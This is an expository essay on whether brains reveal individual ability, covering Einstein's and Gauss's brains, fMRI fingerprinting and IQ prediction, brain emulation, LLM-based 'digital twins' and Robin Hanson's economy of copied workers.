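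Witelson, Kigar and Harvey (1999), in *The Exceptional Brain of Albert Einstein*, studied the overall shape of Einstein's brain. They compared the brain with those of 35 men and 56 women of normal mental ability, and counted a measurement as different if it was at least two standard deviations from the men's average. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams and the men's averaged 1,400, a difference too small to meet that standard. Weight was not a promising measure, because gifted people's brains vary widely in weight. They note that the novelist Ivan Turgenev's weighed 2,012 grams and Anatole France's only 1,017.

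Most other measurements were also normal, but the parietal lobes were unusual. Each half of Einstein's brain was 7.5 centimetres wide at its widest point, compared with an average of 6.5. A fold called the parietal operculum seemed to be missing on both sides, though all 91 other brains had it. Witelson and colleagues had chosen the parietal lobes beforehand, because people use them for spatial and mathematical thinking, so they weren't just picking out whatever looked odd. But if widths follow a bell curve, about one man in 44 would have a brain at least as wide as Einstein's, because the men's standard deviation was half a centimetre and his brain was two standard deviations above average.

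In *The cerebral cortex of Albert Einstein*, Falk, Lepore and Noe (2013) compared 14 rediscovered photographs that Harvey had taken, most of them from unusual angles, with published descriptions of 85 brains. The new angles showed that, contrary to what Witelson and colleagues had thought, Einstein did have parietal opercula and his brain was neither spherical nor symmetrical. Falk and colleagues also reported that the right frontal lobe had four ridges where most people have three, and that the areas that control the face and tongue looked enlarged on the left.

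They also found a large knob in the area of Einstein's brain that controls the left hand, a feature that some long-practising violinists share. Einstein had played the violin since childhood. This is probably the best case anyone has made for reading something from his brain, but it shows skill at the violin, which he never needed for physics.

### The wrong jar

The psychologist Terence Hines reviewed this literature in *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain* (2014) and concluded that none of it links the structure of the brain to Einstein's abilities. Neuroskeptic (2014), in *The Myth of Einstein's Brain?*, quotes Hines's main arguments. Diamond's team had examined seven measures in four areas, which makes 28 comparisons, and one of these was significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone should produce 1.4 such results on average. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of getting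 at least one would be

$$1-0.95^{28}\approx 0.76$$

Hines also objected to after-the-fact explanations. Falk and colleagues connected the enlarged face and tongue areas with Einstein's remark that his thinking was partly "muscular". Hines doubts that anyone who read this remark first would have predicted a larger tongue area. Neuroskeptic adds that researchers can learn little about genius from a sample of one. Hines suggested a better experiment, in which qualified observers would try to tell slides of Einstein's brain from slides of average brains without knowing which was which.

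An accident in Göttingen came close to such a test. In 2013 the neuroscientist Renate Schweizer noticed that magnetic resonance images from 1998, thought to show Gauss's brain, had a bridge of tissue dividing the central fissure, which occurs in fewer than one person in a hundred. According to the Max Planck Society's *Unravelling the true identity of the brain of Carl Friedrich Gauss* (2013), Schweizer checked the drawings Wagner had published in the 1860s. His drawings of Gauss's brain showed no such bridge, but those of the brain of Conrad Heinrich Fuchs, a physician who also died in 1855, matched the images exactly. Someone had put the two brains in each other's jars, probably soon after Wagner finished with them.

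For about 150 years, then, anyone who went to the collection to study Gauss's brain was studying Fuchs's. These researchers described the brain as normal and did not suspect that it belonged to somebody else. A neuropathologist who took a first look at images of Gauss's real brain also found it largely unremarkable. This was not a proper blind test, because nobody had asked these researchers to guess whose brain they had, and a first look could miss a subtle difference. Witelson and colleagues, for instance, cite a 1907 report that Gauss had unusually extensive parietal regions, like those they saw in Einstein.

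Schweizer could tell from the anatomy whose brain it was, but neither Schweizer nor anyone before could tell from the anatomy which man had been the mathematician. Research on living people has found the same contrast between identifying a person and judging their ability.

### Recognising people by their connections

A functional MRI scanner tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have recently been active. It takes a reading about once a second for each cube of brain two or three millimetres wide. Researchers average the cubes into a few hundred regions and calculate a correlation between −1 and 1 for each pair, which measures how closely the two regions' activity rises and falls together. They call these correlations functional connectivity. Two regions with no direct connection can be correlated because a third drives both, so functional connectivity is not a wiring diagram.

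Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, used scans of 126 people on two different days, some taken at rest and others during tasks such as remembering pictures. They divided the brain into 268 regions, so each scan gave a profile of 35,778 numbers, one for each pair of regions. They compared a person's profile from one day with all 126 profiles from a session on the other day, and guessed that the closest match was the same person. The researchers told Medical Xpress (2015) that they were right between 64% and 99% of the time, depending on which sessions they compared. Random guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time.

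This resembles the roadmap's standard for an individual emulation, which requires a copy to be closer to its donor than to any other brain. But the test is easy to pass. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, could identify people from as few as 40 of 64,620 connections, and no particular connections were necessary. If almost any small sample of connections can identify a person, a copy could pass the same kind of test after losing much of what made its donor able.

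### How much a scan says about a test score

Finn and colleagues also tried to predict scores on a test of fluid reasoning. They left out one person, found which connections went with higher or lower scores among the others, and used these to predict the left-out person's score. They repeated this for 118 people, and predicted and actual scores correlated at about 0.5. *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems* reports a weaker correlation, 0.22, using a similar method in a larger group of 318 people.

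Small studies tend to exaggerate such results. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) measured by how much, using data from about 50,000 people in three large projects. In a typical brain imaging study, which has about 25 participants, chance alone can shift a single connection's correlation with ability by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions from equally good data. Journals are more likely to publish strong results, which chance has inflated most.

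Marek and colleagues calculated correlations between brain measures and traits in nearly 4,000 children aged nine or ten. Half of the correlations were no stronger than 0.01, and the strongest that held up in new children was 0.16. Predictions that combined many brain connections did better, reaching 0.39 at best. That prediction was for crystallised intelligence, which means acquired knowledge such as vocabulary, so it partly reflected what the children had already learned.

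Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that a prediction explains. For 0.39 this is $0.39^2\approx 0.15$, or 15%, which leaves 85% unexplained. The typical error of a prediction on the IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, is

$$15\sqrt{1-r^2}=15\sqrt{1-0.15}\approx 13.8$$

Someone who knew nothing about a person would guess an IQ of 100, with a typical error of 15 points. The brain scan reduces that error by little more than one point.

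Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining many brain connections do not always need thousands of people to give results that replicate. This is a reason to trust smaller studies somewhat more, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

Finer measurements of the brain predict intelligence better. The same function sits in slightly different places in different people's cortex, so comparing brains point by point blurs the detail. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* describes a method called hyperalignment, which first matches patches of cortex that behave alike in different brains, even if their locations differ. In 876 young adults, the fine pattern of connections from an average region then explained 27% of the variation in general intelligence, against 15%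 for the coarse pattern. The best of 360 regions reached 39%, though chance probably inflates the top result somewhat. Half of the thirty most predictive regions were in the inferior parietal cortex, where Witelson and colleagues had looked for Einstein's advantage. This mildly supports their choice of region, though it can't show that Einstein's own parietal lobes were special.

The last column of this table uses the formula above.

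| Prediction | People | Score | Correlation | Variation explained | Typical error, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | any | any | 0 | 0% | 15.0 |
| Marek and colleagues, best single connection | 3,928 | Acquired knowledge | 0.16 | 3% | 14.8 |
| *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems* | 318 | Fluid reasoning | 0.22 | 5% | 14.6 |
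| Marek and colleagues, many connections | 3,928 | Acquired knowledge | 0.39 | 15% | 13.8 |
| Finn and colleagues | 118 | Fluid reasoning | 0.50 | 25% | 13.0 |
| *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, average region | 876 | General intelligence | 0.52 | 27% | 12.8 |

More recent studies have used scans in other ways, without a large gain in accuracy. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand* measures how closely a brain's activity follows its large-scale wiring. Averaged over the whole brain, this coupling was associated with intelligence during only one task, and the correlation was 0.11 or less in every other condition. Measured region by region, it predicted intelligence scores in every condition except a movement task. *Genetic contribution to intrinsic functional connectivity underlying general intelligence* reports that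 a model built from one twin's connectivity could predict the other's intelligence only if the twins were identical. This suggests that some of what the scans pick up is inherited, although identical twins may also share more of their surroundings.

### A copy does not need the answer

These weak predictions don't show that an emulation would lose the differences between donors, because the brain profiles behind them are coarse and noisy. Marek and colleagues reduced each brain to 394 regions, which gives 77,421 connections. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, more than a billion for each connection in the profile. Each cortical region averages over roughly 50 million neurons, and the scanner takes one picture in the time a neuron could fire dozens of times. In these children, two measurements of the same connectivity correlated at only 0.48. That noise alone would make a true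 correlation of 0.23 look like 0.16.

Predicting a score also requires describing every brain in the same terms, so that people can be compared, and having a rule that relates those terms to ability. Emulating one donor requires neither, because the builders only have to reproduce that donor's parts and connections. Similarly, someone can copy a strong chess program and a weak one to a new computer, byte for byte, without being able to read the code of either. The copies would still differ in strength, though the person probably couldn't tell from the file sizes which was stronger.

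Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point when they say that builders can emulate a brain without understanding its intelligence. Finer measurements also seem to give more information about ability, which fits this point. But even the fine-grained patterns come from cubes of tissue that hold many thousands of neurons, so they are only indirect evidence about synapses.

The argument holds only if the copy includes whatever makes donors differ in ability. If a quick mind depends partly on the chemistry inside its cells, a model of the wiring alone could lose the advantage. Nobody knows what makes the difference, so nobody could check for it by inspecting the finished model. The builders would have to test the donor before the scan and the copy afterwards, as Linssen and Koene propose. If the copies of a quick donor and a slow donor scored the same, the builders would know that the model left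 something out, but not what was missing.

### Choosing a donor, or improving one

The lack of a theory is a much bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to select a donor from a scan. Suppose a project scanned a thousand adult volunteers, and the scan's predictions correlated at 0.39 with ability. On a bell curve, the ten volunteers with the highest predicted ability would have an average IQ of about 116. The tests that the children in Marek's sample took correlate at 0.90 between sittings, and choosing the ten highest scorers on such a test would give an average of about 136. Marek and colleagues put the cost of scanning at about $1,000 an hour, so scanning is both less accurate and more expensive than testing.

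A scan can still rule people out. It would show a large stroke such as Lenin's, and damage of that size often has obvious effects on ability. A scan would be most useful for choosing among people who can no longer take a test, but it fails to show which of them was more able. If the brains in the two Göttingen jars had been preserved well enough to copy, a builder who lost the labels would have had to run both copies and test them on mathematics to tell them apart.

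Improving a copy would be harder still, because even a strong correlation would not show the builders what to change. A feature that goes with ability may cause it, result from using it, or result from something else that helps. If Diamond was right about the glial cells, adding them to an emulation would reproduce an effect of a lifetime of hard thinking without the thinking itself. Likewise, nobody would expect enlarging the fold that controls a copy's left hand to make it able to play the violin. The statistical models also give little guidance on what to change first. Even with about 2,000 people, Marek and colleagues found that the importance their models gave to particular connections varied from sample to sample.

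A working emulation would make these questions easier to study. Marek and colleagues recommend experiments that measure the same person before and after a change, because the effects are larger than the differences between strangers. Builders could run two copies from the same scan, alter one connection rule in one copy, and give both the same tests. Any reliable difference would come from the alteration. This is close to how Turing's experimenter would have compared child machines, and with enough trials it might find the kind of defect Katja Grace compares to a broken fuel tank. Most changes to a working brain would presumably make it worse, though, and each failed trial would create an impaired copy of a person.

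## One generic brain plus personal differences

If builders could change a working copy in small steps and test each result, they might be able to turn a copy of one person into a copy of another. They would then need only one complete scan. Everyone else could supply cheaper data, such as a coarse scan, a genome or diaries, and the builders would adjust the first copy to match each person.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen examines this plan in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* by asking how much information would have to be added to a computer file of an average human brain to turn it into a particular person. If the addition is much smaller than the file, one detailed map might serve everyone. Branwen thinks it probably is, because people retain little over a lifetime, differ little in their genes, and are easy to predict from a few facts.

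### A billion bits of memory

Branwen takes the size of the file from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. For a model of individually firing neurons, they assumed $10^{15}$ connections at eight bytes each, or 8,000 terabytes. Half of that just records which neurons connect to which. With the more usual figure of 100 trillion synapses, the total would be 800 terabytes. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a similar estimate of about 1,000 terabytes from researchers at the Salk Institute.

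In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) measured what people retain rather than looking at synapses. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, they took tests, often multiple-choice, in which even a vague memory helps. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for correct guesses, and divided the information retained by the time spent studying. Merkle (1988) explains this method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. People retained about two bits per second of study for every kind of material. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

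People also forget. If someone takes in $r$ bits a second and loses a fraction $\lambda$ of the total each second, then after $t$ seconds they hold

$$N(t)=\frac{r}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

With Landauer's values of $r = 2$ and $\lambda = 10^{-9}$, nobody could hold more than two billion bits, however long they lived. Seventy years of waking life would give about 1.5 billion by this formula, close to Landauer's own figure of 1.4 billion. Other methods gave between 0.5 and 3.4 billion, so Landauer settled on roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Turing had guessed the same number in 1950 for the storage a machine would need to play the imitation game.

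Knowing a language takes up little of this. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned roughly 12.5 million bits of information about the language, nearly all of it word meanings.

The table puts these figures and several others from Branwen's essay into one unit.

| Item | Working | Megabytes |
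|---|---|---|
| Model of every firing neuron | $10^{15}$ connections × 8 bytes | 8,000,000,000 |
| Everything a person could type in 80 years, 16 hours a day | 2.8 billion words × 8 bytes | 22,400 |
| Digits a person could take in over 80 years | 3.32 bits a second | about 1,000 |
| An hour's reading a day for 80 years | 40 bits a second | 525 |
| Flashcards, ten minutes a day for 80 years | 240,000 cards × 1,000 bytes at most | 240 |
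| Landauer's estimate of adult memory | $10^9$ bits | 125 |
| One person's genome, as a list of differences from a reference genome | One method of compression | 125 |
| An adult's knowledge of English | 12.5 million bits | 1.6 |
| An IQ score, to the nearest point | About 6 bits | 0.0000008 |

Some of these figures differ from the essay's because Branwen makes mistakes in converting units. A lifetime of typing fills 0.022 terabytes, not 0.22. The total for digits is 8.3 gigabits, not gigabytes, and the essay's own assumptions about reading give 525 megabytes instead of 70. Branwen also puts the information in an IQ score at 1.42 bits, but that number comes from using natural logarithms. The correct figure is about 2 bits, which places a person only to within a standard deviation or so. Giving the score to the nearest point takes 6 bits. The corrections don't weaken the argument, since even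 a lifetime of typing is less than one part in 350,000 of the full model.

Skills that take decades to learn may not need much storage either. Branwen estimates that the trained network of AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, takes up about 300 megabytes. The 50,000 chunks, or familiar groups of pieces, that a chess master knows would need far less. Recording one piece's type, color and square takes just under 10 bits, so 50,000 groups of five pieces would take about 2.4 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes.

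Small personal records can also predict some of the differences between people. In one study that Branwen cites, Facebook posts explained 13% of the variation in measured IQ, close to the 15% of variation in acquired knowledge that Marek and colleagues could explain from brain scans.

### Brains that do not line up

Branwen treats a person as a list of edits to a standard brain, much as a program can store a new version of a long document by keeping the old one and adding a list of edits. This approach works for genomes because everyone has nearly the same three billion positions in nearly the same order. About five million small differences and a few thousand larger ones are enough to describe one person's genome.

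Wiring is harder to describe as a generic brain plus a list of edits. Even among *C. elegans* worms, whose neurons match one for one, 43% of the connections varied between adults. Most neurons in the human cortex, including its billions of pyramidal cells, have no particular counterpart in another person's brain, so an edit would have no matching cell to refer to. A synapse-by-synapse list of the changes that turn one person's wiring into another's could be nearly as long as a complete description of the other person's wiring.

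Two artificial neural networks that start from different random values and learn the same task may score almost equally, although their connection strengths do not match one by one. Averaging the connection strengths of two such networks usually produces a network that works badly. Similarly, a brain built by averaging many people's synapses would probably not work at all.

So the difference in wiring between two people could be enormous while the difference in their behaviour was small. A measure from information theory, Kolmogorov complexity, makes this precise. $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ from $y$. Let $G$ be the generic brain and $P$ the donor's. A builder who wants the donor's actual wiring needs $K(P\mid G)$ bits. A builder who would accept any brain that behaves like the donor needs only

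$$\min_{Q}\,K(Q\mid G)\quad\text{over all brains } Q \text{ that behave like } P$$

This number is at most $K(P\mid G)$ and may be millions of times smaller. Landauer's tests and the Facebook study are evidence only about this smaller number, because they measure what people do.

Even if a short list of edits exists, nobody knows how to write it. One alternative would be to teach the generic copy everything the donor knew, assuming someone had recorded it. At two bits a second, learning a billion bits would take about 24 years of waking time, though running the copy at a hundred times the speed of a brain could cut that to three months. The copy might also learn at a different pace and in a different way from the donor.

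### Why a few bits can matter a great deal

Landauer's estimate probably misses some of what people learn. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how fast people learn to ride a bicycle and left out working memory. Mollica and Piantadosi mention a detailed published critique of the method, to which Landauer replied. Even if the true total were a thousand times larger, it would be 125 gigabytes, or one part in 64,000 of the full model.

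The weaker step in the argument is inferring that personal differences are unimportant because they take few bits to describe. Specifying one of the three billion positions in a genome takes about 32 bits, and specifying the new letter takes at most two more, so a single mutation can be described in about four bytes. Some single mutations cause severe intellectual disability, and the rare variants that van den Berg and colleagues describe lower test scores by 4 to 15 IQ points. A generic brain with personal adjustments could therefore reproduce nearly all of a person's memories without matching how well that person thinks.

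Landauer's explanation for the gap between memory and hardware also counts against the plan. He speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than its memories need. If so, the surplus may help people use the 125 megabytes well, and recall tests would not detect differences between people's surpluses. Branwen sees the surplus mainly as redundancy, and notes that epilepsy patients typically recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain. That suggests some spare capacity, but patients who recover well may still have lost some ability.

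The short list of genetic differences between people does not help much, because genes are instructions for growing a brain. To work out how those differences would change an adult brain, builders would have to simulate its development, including the kind of chance events that gave genetically identical worms different wiring.

How much the choice of donor matters depends on how much fidelity people want. If a copy must have its donor's actual wiring, every person needs a full scan and the donor objection applies as before. If similar behaviour is enough, the builders could make everyone's copy by adjusting one person's scan. Each copy would then learn the way that person does, with any strengths or faults, unless the adjustments happened to change it. A violinist's copy might know the violinist's repertoire but learn new pieces at the speed of the person who was scanned. The choice of that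 person would therefore matter more than the choice of any one donor does when everyone has their own scan.

### Whose brain do the largest simulations represent?

Most large simulations of mammal brains already combine data from many individuals. The Blue Brain Project, which ran in Switzerland from 2005 to 2024, published its best-known model in 2015. The model represents about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of young rat cortex. The team collected the shapes and electrical behaviour of cells from many rats and used software to place the synapses according to statistical rules, so the circuit is not a copy of any individual rat's.

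The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, set out to simulate a human brain but delivered mainly atlases, software and computing services. Its main atlas of the cortex draws on sections of 23 brains and gives the probability that a given point belongs to a given area. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, judges that the project largely failed.

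Tangermann also describes newer work at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, where Markus Diesmann's team showed that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as the human cortex has. The next step is to combine existing models of smaller regions. The network could not have used any individual's wiring diagram, because nobody has mapped one. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, said researchers can make simulations as large as a brain but can't yet simulate the brain itself.

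Fudan University has come closest to simulating one person's brain at full scale. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used one person's magnetic resonance images to build a network of up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The donor appears to be the project's leader, Jianfeng Feng. *Jianfeng's Homepage* has a picture captioned "Our digital twin brain of Feng's brain". According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the model ran on about 14,000 graphics processors and took two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity. The simulation covered about five minutes of activity.

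The model can contain very little of Feng. Magnetic resonance images do not show synapses, so the team had to extrapolate the wiring between neurons. The model also averages about 600 synapses per neuron, which Asimov Press puts at five to ten times too few. Lu and colleagues then adjusted the model until it reproduced the rise and fall of blood oxygen in the real brain. Feng reports a correlation of 0.9 at rest, which mainly shows that the fitting worked. The model might pass a fingerprinting test like the one Finn and colleagues used, but nobody would expect it to reproduce Feng's knowledge of mathematics, because the images could not record what he had learned.

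In 2026, researchers still plan to combine general and personal data in this way. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* summarises a review by researchers at Warwick and Fudan, including Feng. They propose using electron microscopy of small pieces of tissue for fine detail, statistical maps for cell types and circuits, and whole-brain magnetic resonance images to fit the result to one individual. The individual would contribute the coarsest data, while the fine wiring, where learning leaves its traces, would come mostly from other people or from averages. Today's models also mostly do not change with experience. According to University of Warwick's *WMG academic leads digital twin brain review*, the main obstacle is the limit on how much of a living brain anyone can measure, rather than computing power.

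A Stanford initiative plans to learn the model from data instead. Scientists will collect the data over five years and train the model on them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model that only predicts what a brain does would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, not an emulation.

### Copies made from records

Some proposals do not require a complete scan of anyone. In reconstructive uploading, described by Chalmers (2014) in *Mind Uploading*, a superintelligent AI would study a dead person's writings, recordings, genes, medical images and friends' testimony, and work out what brain would fit this evidence. Chalmers thinks even limited records might reveal much about the brain, because the result has to be a possible human brain, which rules out most candidates. As in Branwen's proposal, general knowledge about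 people would supply most of the copy.

Chalmers uses Einstein as an example and asks whether the reconstruction would be Einstein or only a copy. It is also doubtful that the reconstruction would have Einstein's ability, because many different brains could fit the same records. A brain that could discover general relativity and a brain that had only learned the theory very well might write similar letters about it afterwards, and the AI would have to choose between them.

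Records also miss abilities that a person never used. Branwen argues that forgotten causes hardly matter, because their effects show up in a person's life. If abusive parents left someone unable to form romantic relationships, the record will contain no relationships, and the copy needs the inability but not the memory of the abuse. But a talent for mathematics in someone who left school at ten may have had no visible effect, in which case nobody could reconstruct it from a diary.

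Terasem, a movement founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, already collects such records. Members assemble "mindfiles" of photographs, videos, writings and answers to personality questionnaires, in the hope that future software, called "mindware", will use them to recreate the person. The mindfile contains what is particular to someone, so the mindware has to provide the ability to think. Large language models have since become the first software good enough to test as mindware.

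### Giving a language model someone's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults to match the population on age, race, education and other characteristics. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, starting with their life story. The researchers put the transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They then compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, leaving out questions that overlapped with the interview.

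Early reports gave the accuracy as 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was 85% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and report the raw rates of agreement.

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35.0% |
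| Giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model told only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the normalised scale, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The interview alone closed half of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey together closed two thirds. This partly supports Branwen, because 6,500 words is only about 40 kilobytes. When the researchers deleted four fifths of the transcript at random, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The model fills in the rest from general patterns it has learned about people. If someone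 mentions being a full-time student, for example, it can predict that they probably have no supervisor at work.

Another group built a larger public set of copies, Twin-2K-500, from about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the copies had an accuracy of 71.7%, or 87.7% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers, and reproduced only about half of the psychological effects the researchers checked. Accuracy here measures how close a copy's answer is to the person's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a copy that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%.

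Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the same copies on new material. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies and gave the copies the same questions, which produced 164 outcomes to compare. The copies scored 74.8% for closeness to the participants' answers. The same language model scored 74.6% when given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 73.4% when given no personal information. Random answers scored 62.9%. Across people, the copies' answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the model given only demographic facts. The copies' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

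Park and colleagues repeated this last comparison with their newer model and found the reverse. The model with interview and survey data matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the impersonal model's answers 64% of the time. Their model may be better, but they tested it on standard survey questions, while many of Peng's studies used new ones.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also got a higher correlation. They tried 60 ways of building copies of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey, using three language models and different amounts of data. On 183 held-back questions, the best copies scored 78.8% for closeness and reached a correlation of 0.59. Models did better when they had more of a person's answers, but the last quarter of the answers added little. The held-back questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, so some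 were probably easy to infer. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about subjects the original questions had not covered.

A model can also have a low average error without capturing individual differences. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when models predicted people's personality scores, most models' predictions stayed near the population average. Such predictions are rarely far wrong for anyone, but they don't distinguish one person from another. GPT-4 was a partial exception on some traits.

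### The person's ability or the model's

Most of these questions are about opinions and habits, which have no right answer, so the scores are weak evidence of ability. In the two studies by Peng and colleagues that tested factual knowledge, the copies "tended to display perfect knowledge" although the people they copied did not. This happened even though the prompt included each person's answers to 85 questions from cognitive tests, which gave the model evidence of what that person got wrong.

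Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same with newer models and the Twin-2K-500 data. In one task, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many countries there are in Africa, and their estimates usually shift towards that number. The copies gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to 99.95% of cases, depending on the model. In another task, where the best strategy is always to bet on the more likely outcome, every copy did so, compared with about 30% of people.

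Richer information about the person didn't solve this. Interviews and surveys roughly halved seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, but not the copies' tendency to choose more rationally than people do in games with real money. In those games, the copies with the most information predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice.

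The copies do contain some information about ability. Peng and colleagues found that the copies' answers correlated with people's somewhat better on questions about cognitive skills and rationality than on other questions. The copies' scores therefore seem to partly reflect who would do better than whom, while overestimating what most people know.

Clearer instructions may not be enough to make a model perform like the person it is imitating. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who may not always answer correctly. The pupils got 69% right, and the models got between 96% and 98.5%. Of two related Gemini models, the more capable one was less realistic. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the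 pupils' than any of the models did.

Balog and Bakken brought the model's scores closer to the pupils' by limiting the information it could use. The model first extracts a small number of statements from the text, to imitate a child's limited working memory, and then answers from those statements alone. Balog and Bakken were imitating a typical ten-year-old and did not try to match any particular child.

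*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (September 2026) proposes a similar way to restrict knowledge. It describes how hard it is for language models to "unknow" things when they play someone less educated. Its solution is a supervising model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and lets the answer through with that probability. This could lower a copy's performance to a plausible level, but the level would be that of people with a similar background unless the supervisor also had the person's own test results.

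When a language model plays a person, what the model knows often affects its answers. The man who works Searle's water pipes is in nearly the opposite position, since his ignorance of Chinese never affects the answers. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), a model that understands Spanish has to speak for a character who hears a Spanish sentence and cannot understand it. In most of their replies, eleven models with downloadable weights used information their characters could not have, although most of these models could correctly identify what the character could perceive.

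The donor objection assumes that a copy behaves as the donor's brain would, which is false for these copies. Interviews with an average adult and with John von Neumann would give two copies with different memories and opinions, but probably much the same skill at mathematics. Von Neumann's copy could prove only what the language model could already prove, unless the transcript taught it a new method. To behave like the donor, the average adult's copy would have to hide some of its ability. For example, a copy of Searle made from his books and interviews would say that he could not read Chinese, even when answering a question written in Chinese.

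## Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers

True emulations, unlike language models playing a part, would differ in ability as their donors do, so employers would care whose brain they came from. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, bases a forecast on this. He argues that because copying would be cheap and employers would compete, most emulations would descend from a few hundred of the most productive people alive.

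### How one lawyer becomes a profession

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumes that designing a mind is harder than copying one, so emulations arrive before human-level AI. He then imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more copies of her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would not get her job, spouse or possessions and would have to earn its keep. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. If lawyers earn enough, she might agree even if the copy starts out owing money for its hardware.

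The emulated lawyer keeps agreeing to be copied as long as wages stay above her minimum, and each new copy lowers wages a little. They settle near the lowest wage that some capable emulated lawyer will accept. By then many of the original lawyers have lost their work. There are more contract lawyers than before, and a large fraction of them are copies of that one woman. Wages fall this way even if most emulated lawyers refuse to be copied. A few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to agree among themselves to keep wages up.

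This happens quickly because a copy needs no childhood or training. If no emulation knows a trade, an existing one can learn it, provided the trade pays enough to cover the training and somebody will lend the money. Hanson also assumes that governments allow the copying. He expects some trades to be exceptions. Copies in a large family think alike, which is a handicap in creative work but could be an advantage in contract law, where clients would know exactly what to expect.

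Hanson's estimate of the number of donors has changed over the years. In the 1994 essay, he suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job, if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an old emulation, or if hardware were cheap enough to run the early ones very fast. These donors would win partly because their early start would give them more experience and a track record. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk, Hanson (2012) guessed that there would be 300 donors, whom firms would pick for intelligence, conscientiousness and adaptability. In *The Age of Em*, the book that develops the whole scenario, Hanson (2016) expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive families of copies. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said there might be ten billion people to choose from but the new economy would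 use only "the few best".

Less productive emulations would disappear instead of just earning less. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to rent the hardware for one copy, and the best donor's copies do $1.10 worth of work in that time. Copies of someone 15% less productive do about 94 cents' worth, which is less than the rent. A human worker who is 15% slower than a colleague usually still has a job.

The gap matters this much only when wages are close to the cost of hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of that cost once there are 1,000 competing donors and 1,000 useful "tweaks", or small adjustments to the emulated brain. If the best copies earned three times their hardware cost, copies a third as productive could still just about survive.

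Able people earn more today because they are scarce, but employers could copy the ablest emulation as cheaply as any other. In a book excerpt on Econlib, Hanson says that "even the most skilled ems" ("ems" are emulations) could be as plentiful as the rest. Most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy would disappear, and firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Employers would still choose which donors to copy by their ability.

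Some emulations might let anyone copy them for the price of their hardware. Hanson suggested in his 2012 talk that these free emulations would set a baseline, and that other workers could charge only for what they added to it. A donor slightly better than the best free emulation would then be worth very little.

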